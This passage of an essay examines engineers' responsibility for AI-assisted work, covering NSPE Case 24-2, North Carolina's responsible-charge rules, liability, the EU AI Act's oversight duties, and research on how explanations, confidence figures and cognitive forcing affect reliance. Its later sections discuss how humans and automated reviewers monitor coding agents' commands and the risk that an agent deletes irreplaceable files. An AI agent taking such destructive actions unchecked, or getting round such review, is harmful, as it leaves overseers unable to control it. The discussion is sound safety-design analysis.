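The Board's main distinction is sound. Engineer A used AI twice for the same client, and the work was acceptable or unacceptable depending on how Engineer A directed and checked it.

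Two parts of the Board's reasoning are weaker. The Board treats the errors in the plans as further evidence that Engineer A was not diligent. That does no harm here, because the review was already known to be cursory, but it would be a bad general rule. Careful reviewers also miss errors, so a missed error alone is weak evidence of carelessness. The Board also holds that entering the client's data into an "open-source interface" amounted to making it public. Open-source software can run on an engineer's own computer without sending data anywhere, so the Board should have asked where the data went.

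### Responsible charge

Responsible charge is a licensed engineer's duty to direct engineering work personally. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to be active "from conception to completion" and to make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who make them. An engineer who only reviews drawings after someone else has prepared them does not meet the definition.

The reason is partly practical. A finished drawing shows what the designer decided, but not what the designer rejected or never considered. If the engineer directs the vessel program from the start, she has to state which design code applies and how to treat tanks in acid service, so the allowance is likely to come up. If she sees only the finished list, she has to notice that something is missing from several hundred plausible lines. Changes are also expensive after a late review, which gives a tired reviewer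 a reason to accept a doubtful result.

Sealing drawings is also a matter of honesty, because an engineer who seals them is telling the public that a competent person controlled the work. An engineer who seals drawings without that control is selling the stamp, which NSPE's *Responsible Charge Sealing Drawings* calls "plan-stamping" and describes as unethical.

Responsible charge has never required engineers to do all the work themselves. According to NSPE's *BER Case 20-02*, the Board revised an earlier opinion to avoid setting an impossible standard, and accepted that engineers may seal plans they did not personally prepare if they check them. *BER Case 20-02* also acknowledges that NSPE's current definition of responsible charge goes further than this.

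In Case 24-2, Engineer A checked the report after the software had drafted it, and the Board found that the report remained under Engineer A's "direction and control". It is less clear whether an equally thorough check would have been enough for the plans. The Board faults Engineer A for reviewing the plans superficially, which suggests that a thorough review might have been enough. But under the definition the Board quotes, even a thorough review would not be enough if Engineer A had taken no part in the design. The findings on the report and the plans are consistent if prompting the software and observing the site for a year count as directing the report. The Board does not explain how much direction of that kind is enough, and engineers who work with agents need to know.

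### North Carolina's rule and the civil engineers' policy

States license engineers in the US, so the binding rules come from state boards. North Carolina's board, NCBELS, has one of the more detailed sets. Under NCBELS's *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2023), an engineer may seal a document only if she was in responsible charge of the work. She must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, and must meet four requirements:

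- She has the authority to change, reject or approve the work, and uses it both while the work is in progress and at the end.
- She is personally aware of its scope, needs, limitations and special requirements.
- She can answer questions about the engineering decisions in enough detail to show that she understands them.
- She accepts full responsibility, and keeps the records to prove that she was in charge.

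The rule was not written with agents in mind. Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, explains that until May 2024, engineers could be in responsible charge only of their own employees. The amended rule also covers subcontractors and other outsiders. Tripp, the board's lawyer, repeats a ten-question test of responsible charge that a former board member wrote in 2016. Much of it applies to the vessel program, since the engineer sets the criteria, can require changes and is competent in the field. She would have more trouble answering "Did you train the individual(s)?" and showing that she knows the agent's capabilities and methods, which may change with each new version. The test also asks whether she spent enough time during the work to understand its details, and she would have to slow down to meet that requirement.

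Under NCBELS's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), a licensee who uses AI must oversee all data inputs, use only data that a licensee has verified as accurate and complete, and "be capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Evans's slides for licensees, *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), also state that the work must be reproducible without AI.

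Whether the engineer complies depends on what counts as the output. She complies if it is the list of wall thicknesses, because she could calculate them all by hand in a few weeks, but not if it is the program, because she cannot write Python. The narrower reading makes more sense for her job, since people will rely on the thicknesses, but it fails if the plant keeps the program and runs it on new vessels that she never sees. In NCBELS's *NC Bulletin Fall 2025* (2025), the board's then chair, Brenda Moore, recommended that engineers in responsible charge work with people who know AI software to develop ways of reviewing, validating and documenting its output. For the vessel program, that could mean that a programmer reads the code while the engineer takes responsibility for the formula.

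The American Society of Civil Engineers holds in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that civil engineers must remain responsible for planning, design, construction and operation, and that AI cannot replace their judgement or be accountable.

| | North Carolina | ASCE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force | State rule, with guidelines on how to apply it to AI | Policy of a professional society |
| Who is responsible | The licensee, whatever the degree of AI assistance | The civil engineer |
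| Involvement during the work | Direct control and review of work in progress | Not specified |
| Checking the output | Licensee must be able to reproduce it without AI | Not specified |
| Records | Inputs, outputs, methods, tool assessments and validation | Not specified |

The two agree about who is responsible, but only North Carolina's documents give engineers much practical guidance. Other states may follow. The national council of licensing boards, NCEES, has adopted a position that requires independent checks of AI output and calls for its member boards to write specific guidelines. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) passed that position on to licensees and noted that Idaho had not made it law.

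### What engineering firms expect about liability

Being responsible to a licensing board is different from owing money to an injured person. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (August 2026), a report for engineering firms, draws on interviews with 21 people, including firm leaders, clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. The lawyers and insurers expected firms to be liable for AI errors when they rely on AI output without reasonable professional care. The usual test is the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful engineer would have done in the same circumstances.

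On that view, an engineer who checked the vessel program properly and still missed the defect might not be negligent, even though she accepted "full responsibility" when she sealed the results. She would still have to explain the leak, and might have to pay if her contract promised a particular result.

Much then depends on whether she can prove what she did. The people interviewed generally advised firms to document engineering judgement, such as which assumptions the engineer accepted or rejected, but did not think firms needed to record every exchange with an AI system. North Carolina's guidelines call for considerably more, including all data inputs and processing methods, so a firm there should not rely on the interviewees' advice. The report also suggests that lawyers may one day ask why a firm did not use AI to review its work. If AI reviewers become common and reliably find missing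 allowances, not using one could itself be careless.

The report is a useful guide to what informed people expect, but it isn't evidence of how courts will decide. The researchers chose the participants for their experience, and the report says the law is still developing. Several participants compared AI to the structural analysis software that engineers already use. The comparison makes AI seem more reliable than it is, because such software gives the same answer to the same input, and an engineer can test it for a defined use (formal testing of this kind is called tool qualification). The report notes that generative AI's output varies and has omissions that are hard to see.

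### The case against naming a reviewer

ASCE is right that nobody can punish or sue a piece of software. It doesn't follow that the engineer can fairly answer for everything the software does. The argument against naming her goes as follows:

1. It is fair to blame someone for missing an error only if she had authority over the work, enough knowledge to judge it, and a real chance of detecting the error.
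2. A person who reviews fast, opaque AI work may lack at least one of these.
3. Calling her responsible does not supply what she lacks.
4. So calling her responsible may do no more than settle in advance who gets the blame.

The condition about fairness is hard to deny for blame, but it would be false for payment, since insurers and employers often pay for mistakes they could not have detected. Whether reviewers have the authority, knowledge and opportunity to catch mistakes depends on the job. Engineer A had all three, and the client found the faults by looking at the plans. A reviewer who approves an agent's fiftieth command of the afternoon from a single line of text has a much better excuse, and experiments have shown that such reviewers miss most dangerous commands.

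Naming an engineer as responsible for a program does little by itself, but it gives her a reason to demand time, records and a second reviewer before she signs off on it. This helps only if her employer listens.

The philosophical version of the argument predates today's assistants. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the traditional view that a machine's manufacturer or operator is responsible for what it does. If a machine behaves as its manual describes, its operator controls it and can fairly take responsibility. But machines that learn may behave in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, even in principle. Matthias concludes that neither can then be morally responsible or liable, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

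This argument is too quick to infer a lack of control from unpredictability. A dog's owner cannot predict everything it will do, but she can keep it on a lead, and we blame her if she doesn't. The engineer cannot predict what program her agent will write, but the finished program does not change while she examines it, and she decides whether anyone uses it. The responsibility gap is more worrying when an agent acts before anyone can check, for example by deleting a file or changing a valve setting. Matthias now looks to politics for a remedy, and The Irish Times (2023) reports him as saying that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

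Matthias worried that nobody could fairly be blamed, while *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can be blamed unfairly. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure that they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. Elish's cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, whose crew had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

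In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not the company. US accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. The driver did something wrong, but the company had also put her in a job that people are known to do badly, and blaming her alone ignores a problem that the next driver will face too.

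In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out what would have to be true for people to be properly in control of such a system. They give two conditions:

- Tracking: the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them.
- Tracing: one can trace the outcome back to at least one person, among those who designed or used the system, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold her responsible for its effects.

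Having a human in the loop is not enough, because a person who presses "approve" without understanding the system meets neither condition. The agent without the corrosion allowance fails the tracking condition because nothing in the program accounts for acid thinning the steel. An engineer who reads every line of output cannot correct this unless she knows about the acid. The account is more useful than a demand for oversight alone because it shows what to fix. Its weakness is that both conditions come in degrees, and it does not specify how much control a reviewer must have to deserve blame.

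### Accepting, refusing and sharing responsibility

One reply to the argument is that a person can accept responsibility in advance. A licensed engineer does so every time she applies her seal, and in return she may practise a profession closed to others. This settles who must explain the work and possibly who must pay if it is wrong, but it settles less about who is to blame. If a firm tells a junior engineer to seal forty AI-assisted designs a day or find another job, he hardly accepts responsibility freely, and accepting it doesn't give him enough time to check the designs.

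A better reply is that an engineer who cannot check work should refuse to approve it. NSPE's code forbids engineers to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or documents not prepared under their direction and control. An engineer who signs anyway is to blame for signing, which was a decision she controlled. Engineer A may not have been able to review the plans properly before the deadline, but could have asked Client W for more time or paid another engineer to review them. If an employer overrules an engineer's judgement and this endangers the public, North Carolina's rule gives the public some protection by requiring the engineer to inform the client, the regulator and others affected.

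The duty to refuse has two limits. A person has to realise that she cannot check the work, and people who miss a hidden defect are usually confident that there isn't one. She also has to be able to bear the consequences of refusing. Most software developers have no licence that obliges them to refuse, and no licensing board to cite when a manager objects.

Developers and employers can also share liability. NSPE argues in a position statement on AI that people who design, develop or deploy AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive instead focuses on compensation. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim against the maker of defective software without proving carelessness. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They might not help in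 the tank case, since the agent's developer could reply that nobody told the agent about the acid.

Sharing the cost also affects how hard each party tries to prevent errors. In the earlier checking example, the defects that the engineer misses cost an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 20,000 = 600 dollars per program. If the developer could halve the defect rate by training the agent to ask about allowances, this would prevent 30 million dollars of losses across 100,000 such programs. A developer that pays 20 per cent of the losses would save 6 million dollars, while one that pays none has only its reputation and sales as reasons to make the change. If the developer paid for everything, however, the engineer would have no financial reason to do her hand calculation. Each party should bear enough of the loss to make its own precautions worthwhile, but working out those shares is much harder than this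 example suggests.

Together, these replies narrow the argument a good deal, though none defeats it alone. The argument does not excuse Engineer A, but it still applies to a reviewer who had no realistic way to check the work, could not refuse it, and takes the blame while her employer and the developer do not.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with the same problem from the designer's side. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include systems for listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and safety components of certain regulated products. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or market them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. As appropriate, the person who oversees the system must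 be able to:

- understand its capabilities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

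These duties match the conditions for fair blame fairly closely. The power to override or stop the system gives the reviewer authority, the duties about understanding and interpretation give her knowledge, and monitoring gives her some chance to detect an error. The law also requires providers to make oversight possible, and does not treat a person at a screen as enough.

The clause on automation bias is the weakest in Article 14. Knowing about a bias doesn't remove it, and the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who knew of problems with agents were no more careful than the rest. The article also sets no minimum rate for detecting errors and no limit on how many decisions one person may have to review in an hour. A provider could comply with much of it by supplying good documentation and a stop button, and still produce a system whose errors people rarely catch.

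No provider has to comply yet. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The Act as passed in 2024 counts pressure equipment among those products, so an AI system that controls a pressure vessel's safety valve could be high-risk. A general coding agent that writes a program to check a spreadsheet probably isn't.

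### Should the client know?

Clients depend on the engineer much as she depends on her agent, because they often cannot check the work themselves. In Case 24-2, the Board was not quite consistent about whether clients should be told about AI use. It said in its discussion that AI "fundamentally shaped" the report and plans, and that this warranted disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work, but it concluded that Engineer A had no obligation to disclose. The conclusion is easier to defend, because the duty to give credit protects other people's work, and engineers don't have to credit a tool such as a calculator. A better argument for disclosure is that if Client W had known that a new tool had drafted the plans and that Engineer A had only skimmed them, the client could have asked for a proper review before anyone sealed them.

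A couple of the people interviewed for the ACEC Research Institute's report had seen infrastructure owners add contract terms on AI, covering acceptable uses, confidentiality, disclosure or approval. Most of the clients interviewed cared little about whether a firm used AI, and one public owner said, "I care whether the answer is right."

An engineer may still fear that her client will trust her less if she talks about AI. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*. In a simulation made of screenshots and messages, 157 people played a student planning courses with a human adviser. They could not check the adviser's guidance. In three of the six versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser failed to notice at first. Depending on the version, the adviser then used a rule book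 to find the problem, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

Afterwards, participants rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7.

| Who checked the plan | No mistake | Adviser missed a mistake at first | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser alone | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| AI, at the adviser's request | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
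| AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

Trust in the adviser fell on every measure when there was a mistake, even though someone had corrected it. Trust in the AI assistant did not detectably rise when it had caught the mistake. The differences between the three drops in trust in the adviser were not statistically significant, so the table does not establish that automatic checking protects the adviser's reputation. With about 26 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

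Kim and colleagues infer that people continue to hold the human adviser responsible even when AI does part of the work. That may be true, and it would fit Elish's account, but they asked participants about trust, not responsibility. A simpler explanation is that the adviser had missed an invalid course, which is a good reason to trust him less, while the AI had only done what a checking tool is meant to do. The AI was also never wrong, so participants learned little about when to doubt it.

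The most reassuring evidence about disclosure is in the column without mistakes, where participants who knew that an AI system was involved were not detectably less willing to return to the adviser than those who dealt with the adviser alone. This is only a hint about Engineer A's situation, because there the AI drafted the work instead of checking it, and the stakes were higher than a term's timetable. Admitting a mistake seems to be what makes people less willing to return, but an engineer who hides a mistake for that reason leaves the client with more trust in her than she has earned.

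She should tell the client enough to act on. If she writes that an agent wrote the vessel program, that she recomputed twenty vessels by hand, including five in acid service, and that no programmer has read the code, the plant's manager can decide whether to pay a programmer to review it. "We use AI tools responsibly" would not help him decide. She still has a duty to check the thicknesses whatever he chooses, just as a note that AI had drafted the plans would not have excused Engineer A for the missing safety features.

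## Which designs help people rely on the assistant to the right degree?

How well the engineer checks the vessel program depends partly on what the agent shows her. It could give her a bare list of passes, explain each one, attach a confidence figure, or withhold the list until she has worked out a few thicknesses herself. A good design would lead her to accept more right results and reject more wrong ones. Several designs that researchers have tested instead make people accept more results, or fewer, regardless of whether the results are right.

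### Why explanations often fail

Designers hoped that explanations would lead people to accept well-founded answers and reject the others. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which produced the law-test data that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed. In another part of the study, about 100 people in each group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. Those with AI advice saw the system's recommendation and its confidence in it. Some also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the system most.

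| Who judged the reviews | Right answers |
| --- | --- |
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw highlights | 88% |

The difference between the last two rows was not statistically significant. As on the law test, explanations helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. A highlight can accurately show which words the system used and still mislead. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, a system that wrongly classifies it as positive will highlight the praise, and a hurried reader may stop there.

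Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the best evidence for the opposite verdict whenever the system's confidence was low. People then followed the uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not detectably improve. Highlights chosen by a person instead of software made no detectable difference either.

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, so explanations can still lead people to rely on wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants saw right and wrong answers from a language model, with or without explanations and sources. Explanations tended to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. They also made participants more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which is worrying because asking one is among the easiest ways to expose an error.

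One possible reason is that people feel they understand more than they do. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation based on a series of experiments, calls this an illusion of explanatory depth and finds that it can lead to overreliance. The illusion may arise even when users can question the system about its advice in conversation. An engineer who discusses thin-wall theory with her agent for ten minutes may therefore feel that she has checked its advice when she hasn't.

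### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Explanations can still help if they make an answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) treats overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of a right answer, and accept the advice when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. An explanation that doesn't reduce that effort should therefore not change overreliance.

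Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI. Participants had to find which of four exits was the real one, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Without an explanation, they could check the AI's answer only by solving the maze themselves. Some participants saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, so they only had to check whether it crossed a wall. Others got the path in words ("left, up, right, up"), which took more work to trace. The researchers predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance most in large mazes, where they save the most effort, and that easier explanations would reduce it more than difficult ones. They concluded that explanations can reduce overreliance.

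The mazes were a favourable test because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a path through a wall, so anyone who checked the path carefully would find the mistake. When a real assistant gives a wrong answer, careful checking may not reveal the mistake.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, go further and argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. This is a good rule for deciding what the agent should print beside each vessel. Here are two explanations for the 8 mm tank:

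- "The wall passes because standard thin-wall theory gives a required thickness below 8 mm."
- "Pressure 2 MPa, radius 500 mm, allowable stress 140 MPa, corrosion allowance 0 mm, minimum 7.1 mm."

The engineer can't recompute anything from the sentence about theory. With the list of figures, she might check a vessel in one minute instead of spending ten looking up the inputs, so she could check 60 vessels in an hour instead of 6. If 5 per cent of the results are wrong and the errors are scattered at random, a sample of 6 has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one error, and a sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance. The program should print the values it used, because an explanation the agent writes separately may describe a calculation that the program doesn't perform.

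Printing "corrosion allowance 0 mm" also makes an omission visible, but only if the agent knows that an allowance belongs on the list. Fok and Weld think that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Their view is too pessimistic about the arithmetic in the vessel program but right about completeness, because the engineer can confirm every printed figure without knowing whether the calculation needs another one.

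### Confidence figures

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so about 80 per cent of the answers marked 80 per cent should be right. Calibration alone does not make the figure helpful.

Suppose two assistants each judge 200 vessels and are right about 155. The first states 95 per cent confidence in 100 of its judgements and gets 95 of them right, and states 60 per cent confidence in the other 100 and gets 60 right. The second states 77.5 per cent confidence in all 200. Both are perfectly calibrated. If the engineer has time to check 100 vessels and finds every error in those she checks, with the first assistant she can check the less certain group and find 40 of the 45 errors. With the second, she has to choose at random and finds 22.5 on average.

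Calibrated confidence figures can also hide a pattern in the assistant's errors. Of the 100 verdicts marked 95 per cent, the five wrong ones might all concern tanks that hold acid. The figure would then be correct for the group even though the assistant was wrong about every acid tank in it. Because the engineer knows the plant, she can check those five tanks, which would be more useful than checking a random sample.

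Raw confidence scores are often poorly calibrated, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their language model's scores before showing them to people. People working with the AI scored 89 per cent, better than either people or the AI alone. But every group in the main experiment that saw the AI's recommendation also saw a confidence figure, so the gain may have come largely from having a second opinion.

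### Telling users about limits

Developers can also warn users about where a system fails. Ventura and colleagues compared five ways of introducing their system for classifying skin lesions. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw either two confident predictions, two uncertain ones, or one of each. The fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction greatly.

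After the researchers allowed for prior differences between participants, the introductions had no detectable effect on overall trust in the system. Compared with no examples, the warning about limits did affect how people rated individual predictions, but its effect on calibration was inconsistent, appearing against only some of the six measures of performance. There was no detectable difference between people who saw encouraging examples and those who saw discouraging ones.

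The cases people saw seemed to have a much larger effect than the introductions. Each participant saw one of five sets of 15 predictions, and the AI did better on some sets than others. On average, the set explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how far people's trust ratings were from the AI's performance, while the introductions added about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed differences in quality.

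Part of this result, however, follows from how the error is calculated. Someone who gave every prediction a 70 without looking at it would be 5 points off in a set where the AI was right 75 per cent of the time and 25 points off in a set where it was right 45 per cent of the time, so her error would depend on which set she was given. The set explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves, which is a better indication of how much people responded to what they saw.

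A general warning also leaves the user to work out when it applies. The warning "This agent may make mistakes about corrosion" would be more useful beside the acid tanks than on a page the engineer read last month.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept advice. A tool may ask for the user's own answer first, make the user wait, or show the advice only on request. The best-known experiment is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). As Vasconcelos and colleagues summarise it, cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice, but also on right advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

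Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how accurate the assistant is. Suppose that a person using an ordinary display accepts 90 per cent of the assistant's right verdicts and 70 per cent of its wrong ones, and that cognitive forcing lowers these shares to 80 and 40 per cent. For 100 pass-or-fail verdicts, these invented figures give the following results.

| Assistant's right verdicts | Final right answers, ordinary display | Final right answers, cognitive forcing |
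| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 66 | 72 |
| 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 90 | 84 | 78 |

Cognitive forcing improves accuracy with the weak assistant and lowers it with the strong one, even though it reduces overreliance by the same proportion in both cases. But the table gives all errors equal weight. If wrongly passing a thin wall is far worse than wrongly failing a sound one, the engineer might accept lower accuracy to reduce dangerous passes.

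Another weakness of showing advice only on request is that some people seldom ask for it. In a later experiment by Buçinca and other colleagues, people who enjoy effortful thinking clicked to see the AI's suggestion 52 per cent of the time, but people who enjoy it less clicked only 21 per cent.

People will probably look for ways around a design they dislike. If the vessel program required the engineer to type in her own estimate for each of the several hundred tanks, she would soon enter numbers without working them out. The program could instead have her calculate three, including one in acid service, before it displays the list, and then show where her figures differ from its own. This might take her half an hour.

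### Letting a system choose the kind of help

Different kinds of help may suit different people and moments, so a system could try to learn which to give. In 2026, Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) announced experiments with more than 1,000 participants in which a learned policy chose the kind of help. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. An earlier version, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reports the results in detail.

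Participants read about a fictitious person and chose which of two sets of exercises suited that person better. For each question, the policy could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a button that revealed the advice, or no help. The researchers built the policy in three steps:

1. They gave 142 people kinds of help chosen largely at random and recorded how they did.
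2. They sorted the situations into 64 types, according to the person's need for cognition (how much she enjoys effortful thinking), her knowledge at the start, her recent results, the topic of the question, and whether the AI was right.
3. For each type, the policy learned which kind of help had led to the best results.

"Best" depends on the aim, which the researchers set with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

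reward = (1 − λ) × right answer now + λ × right answer later without help

With λ = 0 the policy aims only at accuracy, and with λ = 1 only at learning.

The researchers then tested the policies on 316 new people and later on another 964. In both experiments, people with the accuracy policy did better than people who always got a recommendation and an explanation. In the first, participants with a high need for cognition got 75 per cent right, compared with 59 per cent for people working alone and 71.4 per cent for the AI alone. In the second, those with a low need for cognition got 77 per cent right, compared with 73 per cent for the AI alone. The other group in each experiment did not clearly do better than the AI.

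Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition did better on later questions with the learning policy than with the accuracy policy, but not detectably better than with fixed support. In the second, learning did not differ detectably between the learned policies. Among people with a low need for cognition in that experiment, a fixed design that gave explanations without a recommendation led to more learning than explanations with one, but also to more overreliance. When the AI was wrong, its explanation was a true but unhelpful fact, such as telling someone who wanted flexibility that running is intense exercise. People can think hard about such a fact, learn it and still draw the wrong conclusion.

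The gain in accuracy came mainly from withholding help when the AI was wrong. Harvard SEAS describes the policy as taking into account how confident the AI is, but in the experiments the policy used the answer key to determine whether the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and explain that it removed possible confusion from the results. It also makes outperforming the AI working alone much less meaningful in practice. There were only two sets of exercises, so a system with this information could have been right every time by recommending the other set whenever the AI's choice was wrong.

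With a realistic signal, the benefit could be much smaller. Suppose the AI is right on 75 questions out of 100, people alone are right 60 per cent of the time, and they follow any advice they see. If the system withholds exactly the 25 wrong recommendations, people get 75 + 15 = 90 right. If it withholds 15 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 15 of the right ones, they get 60 + 18 = 78. The experiments support withholding bad advice, but they don't show how often a system can recognise its own bad advice. The agent that forgot the corrosion allowance, for example, had not detected its error.

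*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* extends this idea with a tool that starts with no information about a person and learns which form of support suits her as she works. The tool needs feedback soon after each decision on whether it was right, which is easy to get in a quiz but difficult with pressure vessels. Buçinca and colleagues warn in the earlier version of their paper that employers could misuse personal data such as scores for skill or motivation to think, and argue that users should control what a system records about them.

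### Seeing, predicting and directing each other

The designs so far mostly concern how a person receives advice. When an agent works for two hours on a program, each party also has to follow what the other is doing. Johnson and colleagues, whose account of dependence came up at the start, name three requirements for this:

- Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's situation, knowledge and progress.
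- Predictability means that each party's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- Directability means that each party can influence what the other does.

The engineer can observe the agent if it lists its assumptions as it works. She can predict it if it always puts unanswered questions in the same place and never alters her spreadsheet. She can direct it if she can stop it, change an allowance and have it recalculate without starting again. The agent needs the same from her. It should be able to see which results she has recomputed, know whether she will be available for questions this afternoon, and ask her to have someone measure a wall.

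An interdependence analysis, like the earlier table of required and optional support, can also list what each party has to see. For the vessel program, it could look like this.

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can support it | What the engineer must see | What the agent must see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Converting pressures | Agent | Engineer, who knows the units | The assumed unit and one converted value | Her answer about column "P" |
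| Setting corrosion allowances | Engineer | Agent, by listing tanks whose contents attack steel | Every vessel with an allowance of zero | The contents of each tank |
| Calculating thicknesses | Agent, or engineer for a sample | Engineer, by recomputing results | The inputs for each vessel | Which results she checked and what she got |
| Correcting a fault | Agent | Engineer, by explaining the fault | Every verdict that changed | Her reason as well as the new figure |
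| Accepting the program | Engineer | Agent, by reporting what it left untested | The untested cases | What the plant will use the program for |

The last column is easy to neglect. If the engineer types only that the 8 mm tank needs 10.1 mm, the agent may change only that figure. If she adds that acid will eat away 3 mm, it can correct every tank in acid service. The column for the engineer also helps avoid showing her too much. A complete log of the agent's work would contain every item in that column, but she might have to read thousands of lines to find the twelve verdicts that changed.

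Adaptive support can conflict with predictability. If the agent explains some results and stays silent on others, the engineer has to guess whether silence means doubt, a simple case or a fault in the software. A short label, such as "no recommendation because the inputs conflict", would remove the guesswork. The analysis is a method for designing tools, and its value depends on what the person filling in the table knows, since someone unfamiliar with corrosion allowances would leave out that row.

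### Approving plans, actions or neither

Designers also have to decide when an agent should ask for approval. It can ask before each action, or it can present a plan and then carry it out. He et al. call the second approach a plan-then-execute workflow and study user involvement in both planning and execution.

A plan can reveal a missing allowance early, and it takes less time to approve than individual commands. Approving 40 commands at 15 seconds each takes ten minutes, and most of them would mean little to her. But a plan leaves out details that can do harm. "Remove old results" is a sensible step unless the files the agent would remove include the only copy of last year's inspection data. She could discover that only from the command itself, and only if the prompt names the files.

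A reasonable compromise is to have the user approve the plan and then any action that departs from it or cannot be undone. Limits on which files the agent can touch, and a way to restore them, would make it safer to let the agent take its other actions without approval. Many developers also want these safeguards before they give agents more freedom.

An automated reviewer can take over routine approvals, as in Claude Code, where it caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. It also leaves the engineer fewer prompts to read, and how carefully she reads them depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. Suppose 5 commands in 1,000 are dangerous, and the reviewer flags 89 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. She would face about 24 prompts instead of 1,000, and nearly one in five would be dangerous instead of one in 200. If the reviewer flagged 10 per cent of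 the harmless commands, she would face about 104 prompts, with only one in 23 dangerous, and might soon go back to clicking "yes" without reading carefully.

What happens to a flagged command matters even more. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. If the testers had instead made the final decision on the commands it flagged, and had decided as they did before, they would have stopped only 13 per cent. People might read prompts more carefully if they were rare, but it would be risky to count on that. If a command could cause serious and permanent damage, the check should block it until the user does something more deliberate than clicking, such as typing the name of the folder to be deleted.

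Handing over approvals also leaves the user less informed when she has to evaluate the program. Her approvals may be careless, but they sometimes draw on facts the reviewer lacks, such as which file is the only copy. And if the reviewer is a similar model to the agent, both may misread the same instruction. A short report of what the reviewer allowed, grouped by effect ("changed 14 files, deleted 3, sent nothing outside the plant"), would restore some of her overview without interrupting her.

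### Short tasks with known answers

Most of the experiments on these designs used quick questions. Participants took about 17 seconds on a beer review and about a minute on a law-test question, and the second exercise experiment typically lasted 14 minutes in total. People can put up with a forced answer or a wait for 14 minutes, but over a year they might get used to it, find a way round it or switch to another product, and these experiments cannot show which they would do.

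Each question also had one right answer, such as the exit from a maze, which the researchers had to know to score people. Explanations and confidence figures are harder to use in practice than to study this way, because a correct answer may still not suit its purpose. The vessel program, for example, can calculate every thickness correctly and still be unfit for the plant, and no confidence figure for the arithmetic would show that.

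The AI was also wrong often, on 16 per cent of the beer reviews, 20 per cent of the mazes and over a quarter of the exercise questions. A design that keeps people alert when every fourth or fifth answer is wrong may do little for an engineer who sees one faulty program in twenty. At that rate, even a good display may give its signal too rarely for her to learn to use it.

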